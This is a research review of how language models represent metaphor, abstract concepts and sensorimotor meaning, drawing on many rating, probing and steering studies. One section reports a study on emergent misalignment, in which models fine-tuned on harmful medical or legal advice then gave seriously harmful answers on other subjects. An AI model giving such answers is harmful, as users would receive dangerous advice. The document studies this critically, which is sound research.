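| Model | Phrases with "stand" | "Stand" replaced | Phrases with "on" | Verbs, direction words | Verbs, arrow characters |
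|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The two GPT models matched people moderately well. They did about equally well with and without the word "stand", so they were not relying on that word alone. It is hard to say how close this is to human performance, because Wicke and Wachowiak don't report how well a second group of students would have matched the first. They also didn't compare the models with a simple table of word counts.

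Some of GPT-4's ratings were far from people's. It gave "the barometer stands at 30 inches" the lowest possible score for verticality, where people averaged 4.71. It also gave the clock on the mantle a 1 for balance, where people averaged 4.46. But when the researchers put the clock and "stand in awe" in the same prompt, GPT-4 raised the clock's score to 4 and gave "stand in awe" a 2. People in the original experiment could compare phrases with one another, which a model can't do when each prompt contains only one phrase.

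The verb results would look worse under stricter scoring. Wicke and Wachowiak first compared choices among all four directions and found weaker correlations, so they merged up with down and left with right. That choice is defensible because Richardson's group had analysed its own data the same way. Before the categories were merged, GPT-4's choices of direction words correlated with people's at 0.66 for "up" but only 0.24 for "left".

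Vision-language models, which learn from images as well as text and were shown the actual diagrams, did worst. GPT-4's vision version reached 0.56, and both versions of the open model IDEFICS scored about zero. One of them chose the left-pointing arrow every time. Wicke and Wachowiak suggest that models trained on natural images could not interpret abstract line drawings. If so, the result shows little about whether learning from images improves spatial intuitions.

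### Newer tests of the same kind

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these three experiments on newer models, but there are some related results. *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) compares people's and GPT-4's ratings of how positive motion verbs are. Both rated fast verbs such as "fly" more positively in metaphorical sentences than in physical ones, and slow verbs such as "drag" more negatively. Their absolute ratings differed, however, with GPT-4 rating slow physical motion at 3.14 and people rating it at 4.56.

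Size offers a closer test of a conceptual metaphor. English speakers call an important matter big, and in the Glasgow Norms, a large collection of word ratings, people rate "love" as big and "hush" as small. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 74 people and a range of models to complete comparisons such as "To roar is like a(n)…" with one of three objects. In half of the questions, one object was big, one medium and one small. The researchers matched the words for length and frequency and left out objects too close in meaning to the abstract word.

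If size made no difference, each object would win a third of the time.

| | Big object for a big abstract word | Small object for a small abstract word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 50% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B (text only) | 33% | 35% |
| MiniCPM (Llama 3 8B with image training) | 49% | 45% |
| Vicuna 7B (text only) | 33% | 31% |
| Llava (Vicuna 7B with image training) | 38% | 38% |
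| Qwen 7B (text only) | 41% | 27% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (Qwen 7B with image training) | 48% | 27% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that training on images is crucial for a human-like sense of size. It does seem to have helped the models built on Llama and Vicuna, but it can't be necessary, because GPT-3.5 learned only from text and showed the pattern more strongly than people did. The pattern may also come from English adjectives. Writers call both freedom and galaxies "vast", and removing close pairs of words doesn't remove that connection.

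The same team trained probes on the activations of open models to tell words for big things from words for small ones. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 64% for abstract words and from 51% to 75% for concrete ones, where guessing would give 50%, so the activations encode the size of abstract words only weakly. To show that the two kinds of word share a representation of size, a probe trained on concrete words such as "spaceship" and "dust" would have to sort abstract ones such as "love" and "hush" without further training.

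### What comes to mind for an abstract word

In all of these experiments, the researchers supply either the schema or a short list of answers. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) supplied neither in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 models abstract nouns, asked for whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind, and compared the results with those of people who had done the same task. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in early 2026.

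Their first experiment repeats a German study from 2018, in which ten people listed four properties for each word. The models received 293 of the words in English translation and answered ten times. Each property then went into one of four categories. The example in the prompt was "sympathy", with one property of each kind:

- "hug" is sensorimotor, because people can see or feel it
- "friends" is social
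- "joy" is an internal state or emotion
- "sun" is a verbal association, a category that also takes in other abstract words

Every noun therefore has a profile, such as 50% sensorimotor and 25% emotion. For each of the four categories, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated each model's percentages with people's across all 293 nouns, then averaged the four correlations. They estimate that two separate groups of people would correlate at 0.97. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38.

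| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (with other people) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models named feelings less than half as often as people did and used far more verbal associations. They gave about as many sensorimotor properties as people overall, but often for different nouns. For these three models, the correlation in the sensorimotor category alone was between 0.20 and 0.33. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Gemma 3 27B came last, below the 4B and 12B versions.

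The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, although they came from several companies. Chlapanis and colleagues note that the cause may be overlapping training text and similar methods of further training, rather than anything inherent in learning from language.

A second experiment, based on a 2024 study, asked for five clues that would let a partner guess a word. It used different words and categories, and the best model again reached only 0.37 on abstract words, against 0.92 between groups of people. This helps rule out the possibility that the gap in the first experiment arose because the people answered in German and the models in English. On concrete words the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53. Chlapanis and colleagues take that as evidence that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but even 0.53 is far below the human figure of 0.92, so the gap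 seems to exist for both kinds of word and to be larger for abstract ones.

Several other explanations do not account for most of the gap between models and people. A language model sorted the properties into categories, but the correlations barely changed when two of the researchers sorted them by hand for three models. When asked for twelve properties instead of four, the models still mentioned emotions at about half the human rate or lower. Mixing the answers of all 21 models, to imitate a group of different individuals, raised the correlation only to 0.39.

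The wording of the prompt somewhat affected how closely the models resembled people. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Asking the models to recall their own experiences of what the word described made all three less like people, perhaps because they had no such experiences to recall.

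Part of the gap comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two models before and after this training, using the same prompt. Qwen3 8B's correlation with people fell from 0.45 to 0.36, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 0.41 to 0.37. Both also mentioned feelings less often afterward. A model that has learned to explain words may well give near-synonyms where a person thinks of a hug. The training explains only part of the gap, though, because the raw models also used far too many verbal associations.

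### Rating a word and thinking of one

The same 21 models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the dimension. In this task, which follows a 2017 study, people and models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The statements covered 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, morality, movement, space and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

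The two tasks used different sets of words, so the researchers also compared the results on the 93 nouns and three categories that both tasks shared. On these, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

"Stability" shows how a model can do well at one task and badly at the other. One prompt in *The Grounding Gap* gives "balance, rock, foundation, calm" as sample properties for it. People feel balance in their bodies, they can touch a rock, and calm is an internal state. Suppose a model answers with "security, order, permanence, economy" instead. These are reasonable answers, but a coder would probably count all four as verbal associations, so the model's profile for the word would contain no feeling. If we then ask the same model how strongly it relates stability to human emotion, it may well answer 5, much as a person would, because it has learned from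 many sentences about people who long for a stable home.

The question in the rating task mentions emotion, so the model only has to judge how much of it there is. In the listing task, the model has only four places to fill and must choose "calm" over other words it could produce. A model can have the information about emotion and still almost never list it. Such a model would pass a test that mentions emotion but give quite unhuman answers in ordinary conversation, where nobody mentions it.

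Wicke and Wachowiak's first two experiments are rating tasks in this sense, because the prompt names verticality or support and explains what it means. Their correlations of around 0.6 are evidence that GPT-4 can judge how vertical a phrase is, but not that verticality plays any part when GPT-4 reads the phrase for another purpose. The same distinction may explain some of the disagreement in this field. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) argues that predicting language is enough to produce human-like concepts. But its main task is a reverse dictionary, in which the model names a concept from its description, so the prompt again supplies much of the content.

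### Features inside two small models

Chlapanis and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to examine features inside Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They wrote riddle-like sentences ending in each of 425 nouns, removed the final noun, and recorded which features were active just before the model would have produced it. A feature became a candidate if it was active for at least five nouns of one kind, such as social nouns. They then prompted the models for properties of the nouns in the rating task and compared each candidate's activity with people's ratings.

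For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. Picking the best of many features inflates the correlations somewhat, but chance alone would not produce values as high as 0.6 to 0.8 over hundreds of nouns.

The gap between the information a model has and the information it uses was even wider in the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked it to rate nouns on sensory dimensions, its ratings were almost uncorrelated with people's (−0.09). Yet one of its features, which responds mainly to edible things, correlated with people's sensory ratings at 0.58.

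What the features represent is less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled several of them from the nouns that activated them. It labelled a feature that tracked emotion ratings "emotional and motivational states". But a feature that tracked ratings for time had to do with advantages and setbacks, and one that tracked movement had to do with forceful or momentous events. The correlations for time and movement were lower, at about 0.4. A feature can follow people's ratings of a dimension fairly well while representing something else that tends to occur with it.

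Chlapanis and colleagues also steered the 4B model by holding one feature at a high value while the model listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, the internal-state feature raised internal states by 9.4, and the sensory feature raised sensorimotor properties by 5.3. This shows that the features influence the output. The researchers rightly treat the experiment as a check on their method, not as a way to close the gap. It also doesn't test metaphor, because strengthening a sensory feature to get more sensory words involves only one domain.

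### Why a grounding gap is not an absence of metaphor

*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* defines grounded cognition as the study of how concepts get their meaning from perception, action and similar systems. Conceptual metaphor is one way this could happen for abstract concepts, but there are others. For example, a hug can ground the concept of sympathy because hugging is part of situations in which people sympathize, and this doesn't require understanding sympathy in terms of another domain. A model that never links sympathy to hugging is therefore missing a human association that isn't a metaphor.

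A model's answer can also contain a spatial metaphor and still count towards the gap, because the categories in *The Grounding Gap* don't record whether an answer is metaphorical. For example, "foundation" is a natural answer for "stability", and it comes from the metaphor that treats lasting things as solid structures. A coder could call it a sensorimotor property, since people can see the foundation of a house, or a verbal association, since "stable" and "foundation" so often appear together. If the coder chooses the second, the answer counts towards the gap.

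A mapping can work without a basis in bodily experience, so a model could inherit "more is up" by representing height and using that representation to reason about quantity. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence for the first step. It reports that a language model encodes literal spatial relations as consistent directions in its activations, and that these directions combine in an orderly way. The analysis covers only a limited set of relations and leaves out movement. A model could therefore have a usable representation of space, and even apply it to abstract subjects, while listing far fewer feelings than people do.

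The grounding gap is better evidence against the claim that models have absorbed from text all the experience that people attach to abstract words. Models' behaviour on this task clearly does not reflect all of that experience.

### Senses and movement

If metaphors carry structure from the physical world to abstract topics, it matters how much a model has learned about the physical world. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It compares ratings of about 4,400 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with ratings by thousands of people. Six of the rated dimensions were about how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five were about actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or foot. The other seven, such as how pleasant or exciting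 a word is, were not tied to a particular sense or action.

The models at first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so Xu and colleagues instead asked how much people experience each thing.

They then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The model did no worse than a person in 16 of the 28 comparisons on general dimensions (four models on seven dimensions each), 4 of the 24 on the senses, and 2 of the 20 on actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sense and action results in which a model did no worse.

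Most of these models date from 2023, and the result for the senses is out of date. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the ratings of the largest models of 2026 correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.89 on sensory dimensions, higher than on emotion and morality. Movement is still a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses but 0.12 on movement, and larger models weren't reliably better. Chlapanis and colleagues asked only one question about movement, though, so their evidence on it is weaker than that of Xu and colleagues, who asked five.

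Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness. People may rarely write about how they move, because readers already know how to do things like lift a cup, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. The first would affect any model that learns from text. The difference between action and sight matters for the theory of metaphor because several image schemas, including force and balance, come more from action.

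Some of the apparent gap comes from how models answer. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. They measured how closely the model's ratings grouped other words as people's did, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on actions.

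Wu and colleagues conclude that the training reorganized the model's representations, but they infer this from its ratings and did not examine its activations. Training on a few thousand numbers seems more likely to have taught the model how to turn knowledge it already had into a rating than to have taught it what the world feels like. That would also explain why the improvement carried over to another language. When the team trained the model on questions and answers, its ratings hardly improved.

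### Whether training on images helps

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was trained on images, matched people better than GPT-3.5, which was not. The improvement was greatest on dimensions close to vision, such as how easily something can be pictured. A dimension's closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between the two GPT models, but only 26% between PaLM and Gemini. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) treat this as evidence that visual input adds something to language. But the models also differed in other ways, and their makers have not published enough about the training to separate the causes.

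Comparisons of more closely matched models have produced conflicting results. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared text-only Llama models with vision models built on top of them, giving both only text. The vision models answered more questions correctly (77.5% against 68.0% for the smaller pair), and their advantage was largest on questions full of concrete words. But they also did better on the most abstract questions, and they are larger and had extra training, so images may not fully explain their advantage.

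In the data from Chlapanis and colleagues, the text-only member of each Qwen3 pair had the better sensory ratings:

| Model | Trained on images | Sensory ratings | Movement ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | No | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Yes | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
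| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |

This shows that a model can give fairly human-like sensory ratings after learning only from text. It doesn't show that training on images does harm, because the Qwen3 pairs may differ in other ways too. Image training also didn't narrow the gap when the models listed properties. Images probably help with words for visible things, but there is little sign so far that they make a model's abstract concepts more like people's.

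### What people born blind learn from language

Studies of people blind from birth are another way to find out what language can transmit. Xu and colleagues cite several in which such people understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. Colour is especially useful here because only sight detects it, so a person blind from birth who knows that orange is closer to red than to blue must have learned this, directly or indirectly, from what other people say.

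Models trained on text can learn some of the same things. Ciaccio and Rinaldi cite work showing that language models reproduce people's associations between colours and adjectives. This work and the studies of blind people make it hard to argue that a learner must experience a domain to learn its structure.

Blind people do have plenty of direct experience of space, since they reach into containers, climb stairs and keep their balance. *The Missing Root* (2026), which holds that text-only models can only imitate spatial understanding, uses blind people's spatial skill to argue that a grasp of geometry depends less on mental pictures than on a sense of surfaces, positions and movements, which touch can supply. Its description of text-only models as "blind to form" is too strong if models do encode spatial relations, but the paper is right that blindness is a poor comparison for having no body.

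Blind people also learn from far less language than language models do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the text used to train GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years to read. Unlike a text-only model, a blind child learning colour words can connect them to a world they already know through touch, sound and movement.

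## How models represent literal and metaphorical meaning

"Warm" describes a temperature in "warm coffee" and a manner in "warm welcome". A model that handles both phrases correctly might use what it has learned about temperature to process "warm welcome", or it might have learned two separate senses that share only a spelling.

A model's ability to name the literal meaning behind a metaphor doesn't show that it uses that meaning when it processes the metaphor. In *Science Is Exploration*, Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024) asked three GPT models whether each word in a sentence had a more basic meaning, usually a more concrete or bodily one. In a sample of 100 sentences from *Metaphors We Live By*, every model found all the metaphors in more than 60 sentences and gave plausible basic meanings for all of them in more than 50. The models also reported many metaphors that weren't there, and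 all three missed the container word "in" in a sentence about a field of vision. Even a perfect score would show only that a model knows the history of its words, just as people can know that "muscle" comes from the Latin for "little mouse" without thinking of mice when they use the word.

Some of this success may come from the word alone, regardless of context. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for literal substitutes for a metaphorical word, both in its sentence and in isolation. Some associations stayed the same with or without the sentence. These fixed associations may help a model with familiar metaphors, such as "a warm welcome", but mislead it when the metaphor is new.

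### A subspace that flips the label

In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) examined the internals of seven open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Their main dataset pairs adjectives with nouns in eight domains, including temperature, depth, light and taste. "Warm coffee" is labelled literal and "warm welcome" metaphorical. Li and colleagues turned each pair into a sentence ("The coffee is warm"), showed the model a few labelled examples and asked for the label. The models were right 80% to 91% of the time.

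They used activation patching to find where a model keeps the information it uses for this answer. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The wit is dry" and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "The skin is dry", replacing the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "metaphoric". They repeated this for every token and layer. The swap affected the answer at the word that differed and at the very end of the prompt, as expected, but also at the full stop after the sentence and the token just before it. A full stop has no literal or metaphorical sense of its own, so the model has apparently stored something there about the sentence as a whole.

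The activations at that full stop are a long list, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues searched for a small part of it that would flip the label by itself. They trained a matrix R, whose columns are 16 or 32 directions at right angles to one another, and left the model's own weights alone. The intervention replaces the activations h with

h − RRᵀh + RRᵀs,

where s comes from sentences of the other kind. The second term removes whatever h contains along the chosen directions, and the third puts in what a sentence of the other kind would have there. Everything else in h stays as it was.

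The table shows how often the intervention worked. The first column covers new sentences. The second covers sentences that the model had labelled wrongly, where the intervention pushed it towards the right answer. For the last two columns, the model explained the adjective's meaning in its own words, and another model judged whether the explanation had changed from literal to metaphorical or the reverse.

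| Model | Label flipped | Wrong label corrected | Explanation became metaphorical | Explanation became literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81% | 86% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 71% | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 65% | 28% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 45% | 19% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 61% | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 61% | 47% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 91% | 15% | 19% |

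The subspace clearly affects the label, but it affects free text much less, even though Li and colleagues made the intervention five times as strong there. A cruder method, adding the whole difference between the average metaphorical and literal activations, produced more metaphorical explanations in six of the seven models, with a maximum of 52%. In one successful case, Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery" without steering and as "extremely cold and unfriendly" with it.

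Li and colleagues also asked whether there is one subspace for all metaphors or a separate one for each domain. They trained one subspace on all eight domains together and others on single domains, and tested both on new examples. Because the pooled subspace had the advantage of more training data, they repeated the comparison for Gemma 2 9B with the data from each domain cut to the size of the smallest. These are some of the rates at which the label flipped in that model:

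| Domain | Trained on this domain only | Trained on all domains | Trained on all domains, less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 23% | 92% | 86% |
| Taste | 59% | 83% | 75% |
| Temperature | 58% | 65% | 45% |
| Light | 52% | 58% | 41% |

They conclude that the models have a general concept of metaphor. The evidence for this is good for depth. For temperature, pooling data across domains helped with the full data but hurt once the data were cut, so part of the difference between "warm coffee" and "a warm welcome" may be specific to temperature. The pooled training set also contained examples from every domain, including the one being tested. A stricter test would train the subspace on depth alone and check whether it flips the label for temperature.

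The transfer between datasets was closer to such a test. Li and colleagues took the difference between the model's average activations for metaphorical and literal adjective sentences, and applied it to noun sentences like "The book is a puzzle". In Llama 3.1 8B, this adjective direction moved the model's answers for literal noun sentences 25% of the way towards its answers for metaphorical ones, compared with 47% for other adjective sentences. A direction from nouns moved its answers for literal adjective sentences 67% of the way. Both effects were smaller for shifts from metaphorical to literal.

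These models internally mark a use as metaphorical, and they use the mark when someone asks for the label. This isn't evidence that they understand welcomes in terms of temperature. Li and colleagues chose the directions for their ability to turn "literal" into "metaphoric", and a direction could do that without containing anything about heat. A reader could get most of the labels right from the noun alone, since nobody can touch a welcome or wit. The explanations don't rule out this shortcut, because the judging model had instructions to count physical properties as literal and abstract or emotional ones as metaphorical.

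### Metaphor or abstractness?

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, tested how well abstractness alone distinguishes figurative from literal language. People rate "apple" as very concrete and "justice" as very abstract. The researchers collected Wikipedia sentences with nouns from both ends of this scale, asked four models how concrete each noun was in its sentence, and saved the activations at the end of the question. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for abstract nouns from the average for concrete nouns to get a direction. They then combined these into a single direction for the whole model.

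The researchers used no metaphor labels to make the concreteness direction. When they compared a literal use of a noun with a metaphorical one in Llama 3.1 8B, the literal use lay further towards the concrete end about 96% of the time on one dataset and 93% on another. Classifiers trained on each dataset with all 4,096 numbers in the activations, rather than this single direction, did only slightly better, at 98% and 95%.

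The direction did worse on metonymy, as in "the church joined the movement", where "church" stands for its members. It ranked the literal use as more concrete only 60% of the time on one dataset and 86% on the other. A measure of concreteness should do worse here, since the members of a church are as physical as the building. The result suggests that the direction detects figurative language only when the figurative meaning is abstract.

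For the causal test, Ghosh and Jiang pushed each model's activations along the direction while it rewrote sentences. They asked for clear, natural rewrites and didn't mention metaphor in the prompt. Two people judged 100 rewrites in each condition.

| Model | Literal sentence became figurative: steered | Unsteered | Figurative sentence became literal: steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0 | 71 | 42 |
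| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 0 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0 | 75 | 39 |

The direction has some influence on what the models write, but it may not affect concreteness alone. In one steered rewrite, a heavy door "battled" a woman's attempts to push it open, and in another a path "marched" hikers through a forest. The door and the path are as concrete as before, but the style has changed. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may carry other factors that go along with concreteness. They compared steered rewrites with unsteered ones, not with rewrites steered by a push of the same size in a random direction.

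The two studies found opposite results. Li and colleagues found it easier to make a literal use metaphorical than the reverse, and suggest that a metaphor is hard to read literally. Ghosh and Jiang found it easier to make figurative sentences literal, and suggest that figurative language is hard to produce. Both explanations seem reasonable, but neither fits the other study's result. The results probably differ because rewriting a plain sentence as a metaphor requires invention and explaining an adjective does not.

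Two other studies make it less likely that the mark reflects only abstractness or only particular words. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations for plain image captions from those for figurative sentences to get directions for each of six languages. When they steered Qwen3-8B with the metaphor direction for the language it was writing in, the share of continuations containing a metaphor rose from 35% to 65% in English and from 28% to 84% in Italian, but did not rise in Bengali. Random directions generally had little effect. Across 408 comparisons covering metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm, a direction from one language raised the rate of the intended figure of speech in another from 12% to 20% on average. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that metaphorical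 words change a model's activations across its layers in a different pattern from literal ones, and that the difference follows the figurative wording and not just the sentence's meaning.

### One mark or many mappings?

In Lakoff and Johnson's theory, "warm welcome" is a metaphor because of a connection between temperature and affection, and "bright child" is a metaphor because of an unrelated connection between light and intelligence. The theory therefore does not predict a general mark for metaphor. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, found something closer to their account in Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters.

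Tuomi gave the model literal and metaphorical passages for "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy". For "cold", the literal passage described extremely cold ice in a bucket and ended at "The temperature was", while the metaphorical one described an extremely cold reception at a party and ended at "The atmosphere was". The difference between the model's activations on the literal and metaphorical passages gives a direction for each word. If the model had only a general marker for metaphor, the four directions would be nearly the same. The directions for "cold" and "heavy", whose metaphorical senses both described moods, had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The direction for "bright", whose metaphorical sense described intelligence, had similarities between 0.03 and 0.14 with the others. When Tuomi strongly pushed a passage about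 a heavy mood in the literal direction for "cold", the model continued with "below zero" rather than anything about weight.

Tuomi suggests that a model represents a metaphorical use as the literal representation plus an offset towards the target domain, which would be a conceptual metaphor in vector form. The passages don't establish this, because they end with different nouns. A model has to distinguish "temperature" from "atmosphere" whether or not there is a metaphor nearby, so the four directions may reflect only the change of topic. Tuomi's result is also compatible with a general mark of metaphor. Li and colleagues pooled thousands of pairs, which would have tended to average out anything specific to one topic, whereas Tuomi looked at one word at a time, where the topic dominates.

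Another of Tuomi's experiments shows that a model can represent a literal meaning without that meaning affecting its predictions. Tuomi measured three differences between the activations for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was": how edible the thing is, how much it is like a pet, and how hot it is. Changing the first two together in the "cold dog" activations was enough to make the model predict words about food instead of words about an animal. Changing the temperature had no effect. A probe might well find heat in the model's activations for a hot dog, even though the model doesn't use the heat to identify it as food. Similarly, a model could represent literal warmth in "a warm welcome" without using it to interpret the phrase.

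### Metaphors and the spread of harmful advice

If metaphors connect domains inside a model, they might also affect what it learns from training. A model trained further on harmful advice about one subject often starts giving harmful answers about others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that metaphors help cause this spread. For example, "bypass" literally means going around an obstacle, and writers apply it to both medical rules and security controls.

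In their first experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two models on 42,700 ordinary poems, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice and DeepSeek-R1-8B on harmful legal advice. The table gives the percentage of answers on other subjects that a grading model rated as seriously harmful. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common falsehoods.

| Model | Test questions | Without poetry | With poetry |
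|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 13.5 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 7.0 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Medical | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 34.5 | 49.5 |

Poetry made a large difference, but poems contain much besides metaphor, so Hu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-8B on the same poems with the metaphors masked. Harmful answers to security questions still rose from 7.0% to 12.9%, 63% of the increase that the full poems caused. For medical questions, the masked poems produced 44% of the increase. The masking missed some metaphors, so metaphor could account for more of the effect than this comparison shows. However, the study didn't compare the poems with ordinary prose. Further training on almost any text that isn't a helpful conversation might weaken a model's earlier safety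 training, in which case poetry would have no special role.

The second experiment left out the poems and changed the harmful advice. Hu and colleagues had a model find 49,772 metaphors in about 19,000 harmful medical answers. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the answers with these metaphors masked and another copy on answers with the same number of random tokens masked.

| Model | Test questions | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked |
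|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 37.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Legal | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.8 | 46.0 |

The drop from 47.1% to 28.8% is the most impressive figure in the paper, and the other differences are all in the same direction. But the control may be unfair. Random masking often removes words like "the" and "of", whereas a metaphor detector picks out phrases like "drove home the point". Masking metaphors probably removes more meaning, so the model may learn less from the harmful advice. The detector also makes many mistakes. On a standard benchmark, only 49% of the words it flagged were metaphors according to human annotators. A better control would mask literal words that match the metaphors in part of speech and frequency.

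Hu and colleagues found that masking metaphors also made fine-tuning on harmless answers less effective at reducing harmful ones. They fine-tuned a misaligned Qwen3-32B on ten harmless answers. The model then gave answers of the most harmful grade to 24.5% of questions if the metaphors in the harmless answers were masked, and to 16.5% if random tokens were masked instead. This fits the idea that metaphors help what a model learns in one domain spread to others, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that masking any meaningful words weakens training. Their analysis of features inside Qwen3-32B slightly favours the first idea. With metaphors masked, features linked to harmful answers across domains changed less during fine-tuning, while those linked only to harmful medical answers changed as much or more.

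The human check on the grading is more reassuring than Hu and colleagues' own summary of it. Grading looks like another weakness of the experiment because Qwen3-32B was the subject, the metaphor detector and the grader. But the paper includes a full comparison of human and model grades for 100 reasoning traces from each condition. In total, people found 66 serious cases with random masking and 37 with metaphor masking, while the model found 54 and 42. If the human graders did not know which condition each trace came from, the model's grading understated the difference between conditions.

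Masking metaphors in the advice therefore seems to have reduced the spread of harm in Qwen3-32B. It is still unclear whether this happened because they were metaphors, and none of the masking experiments took their source domains into account. If metaphors work by carrying structure from a source domain, replacing a journey metaphor with a machine metaphor should change what kind of harm spreads, not only how much.

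### Heating the person and befriending the soup

Tuomi's hot dog experiment was the only one of these to use a direction that contrasts hot with cold, and it measured whether the model expected food or an animal. To test whether "warm welcome" draws on temperature, researchers need a hot-cold direction and a question about friendliness.

Researchers could derive a temperature direction from sentences such as "Steam rose from the pan" and "Frost covered the pan", avoiding "warm", "cold" and every other temperature word that people also apply to character. They would then add this direction to the activations for a name in a neutral description, such as "Maria works at the library", and ask the model whether Maria is more likely to help a lost visitor or ignore one. To test the reverse, they would derive a friendliness direction from sentences about people helping or snubbing one another, again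 with no temperature words, add it to the activations for "soup", and ask whether the soup is nearer to 20 or 70 degrees. If temperature and friendliness share only a word, neither test should show much effect. If they share structure, both should show an effect, and if the relationship is metaphorical, the effect should be larger when the temperature direction is added to "Maria" than when the friendliness direction is added to "soup".

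Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, developed a suitable method for this test. They pushed the activations for a word along one scale, such as ugly to beautiful, and measured how the model then rated the word on others, such as hard to soft. They changed only the word's own tokens, so the push could affect the answer only through the model's representation of that word. The side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two scales. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if it fully determined the side effects, temperature would affect friendliness exactly as much as friendliness affected temperature. Evidence for metaphor would have to be a difference between those two effects.

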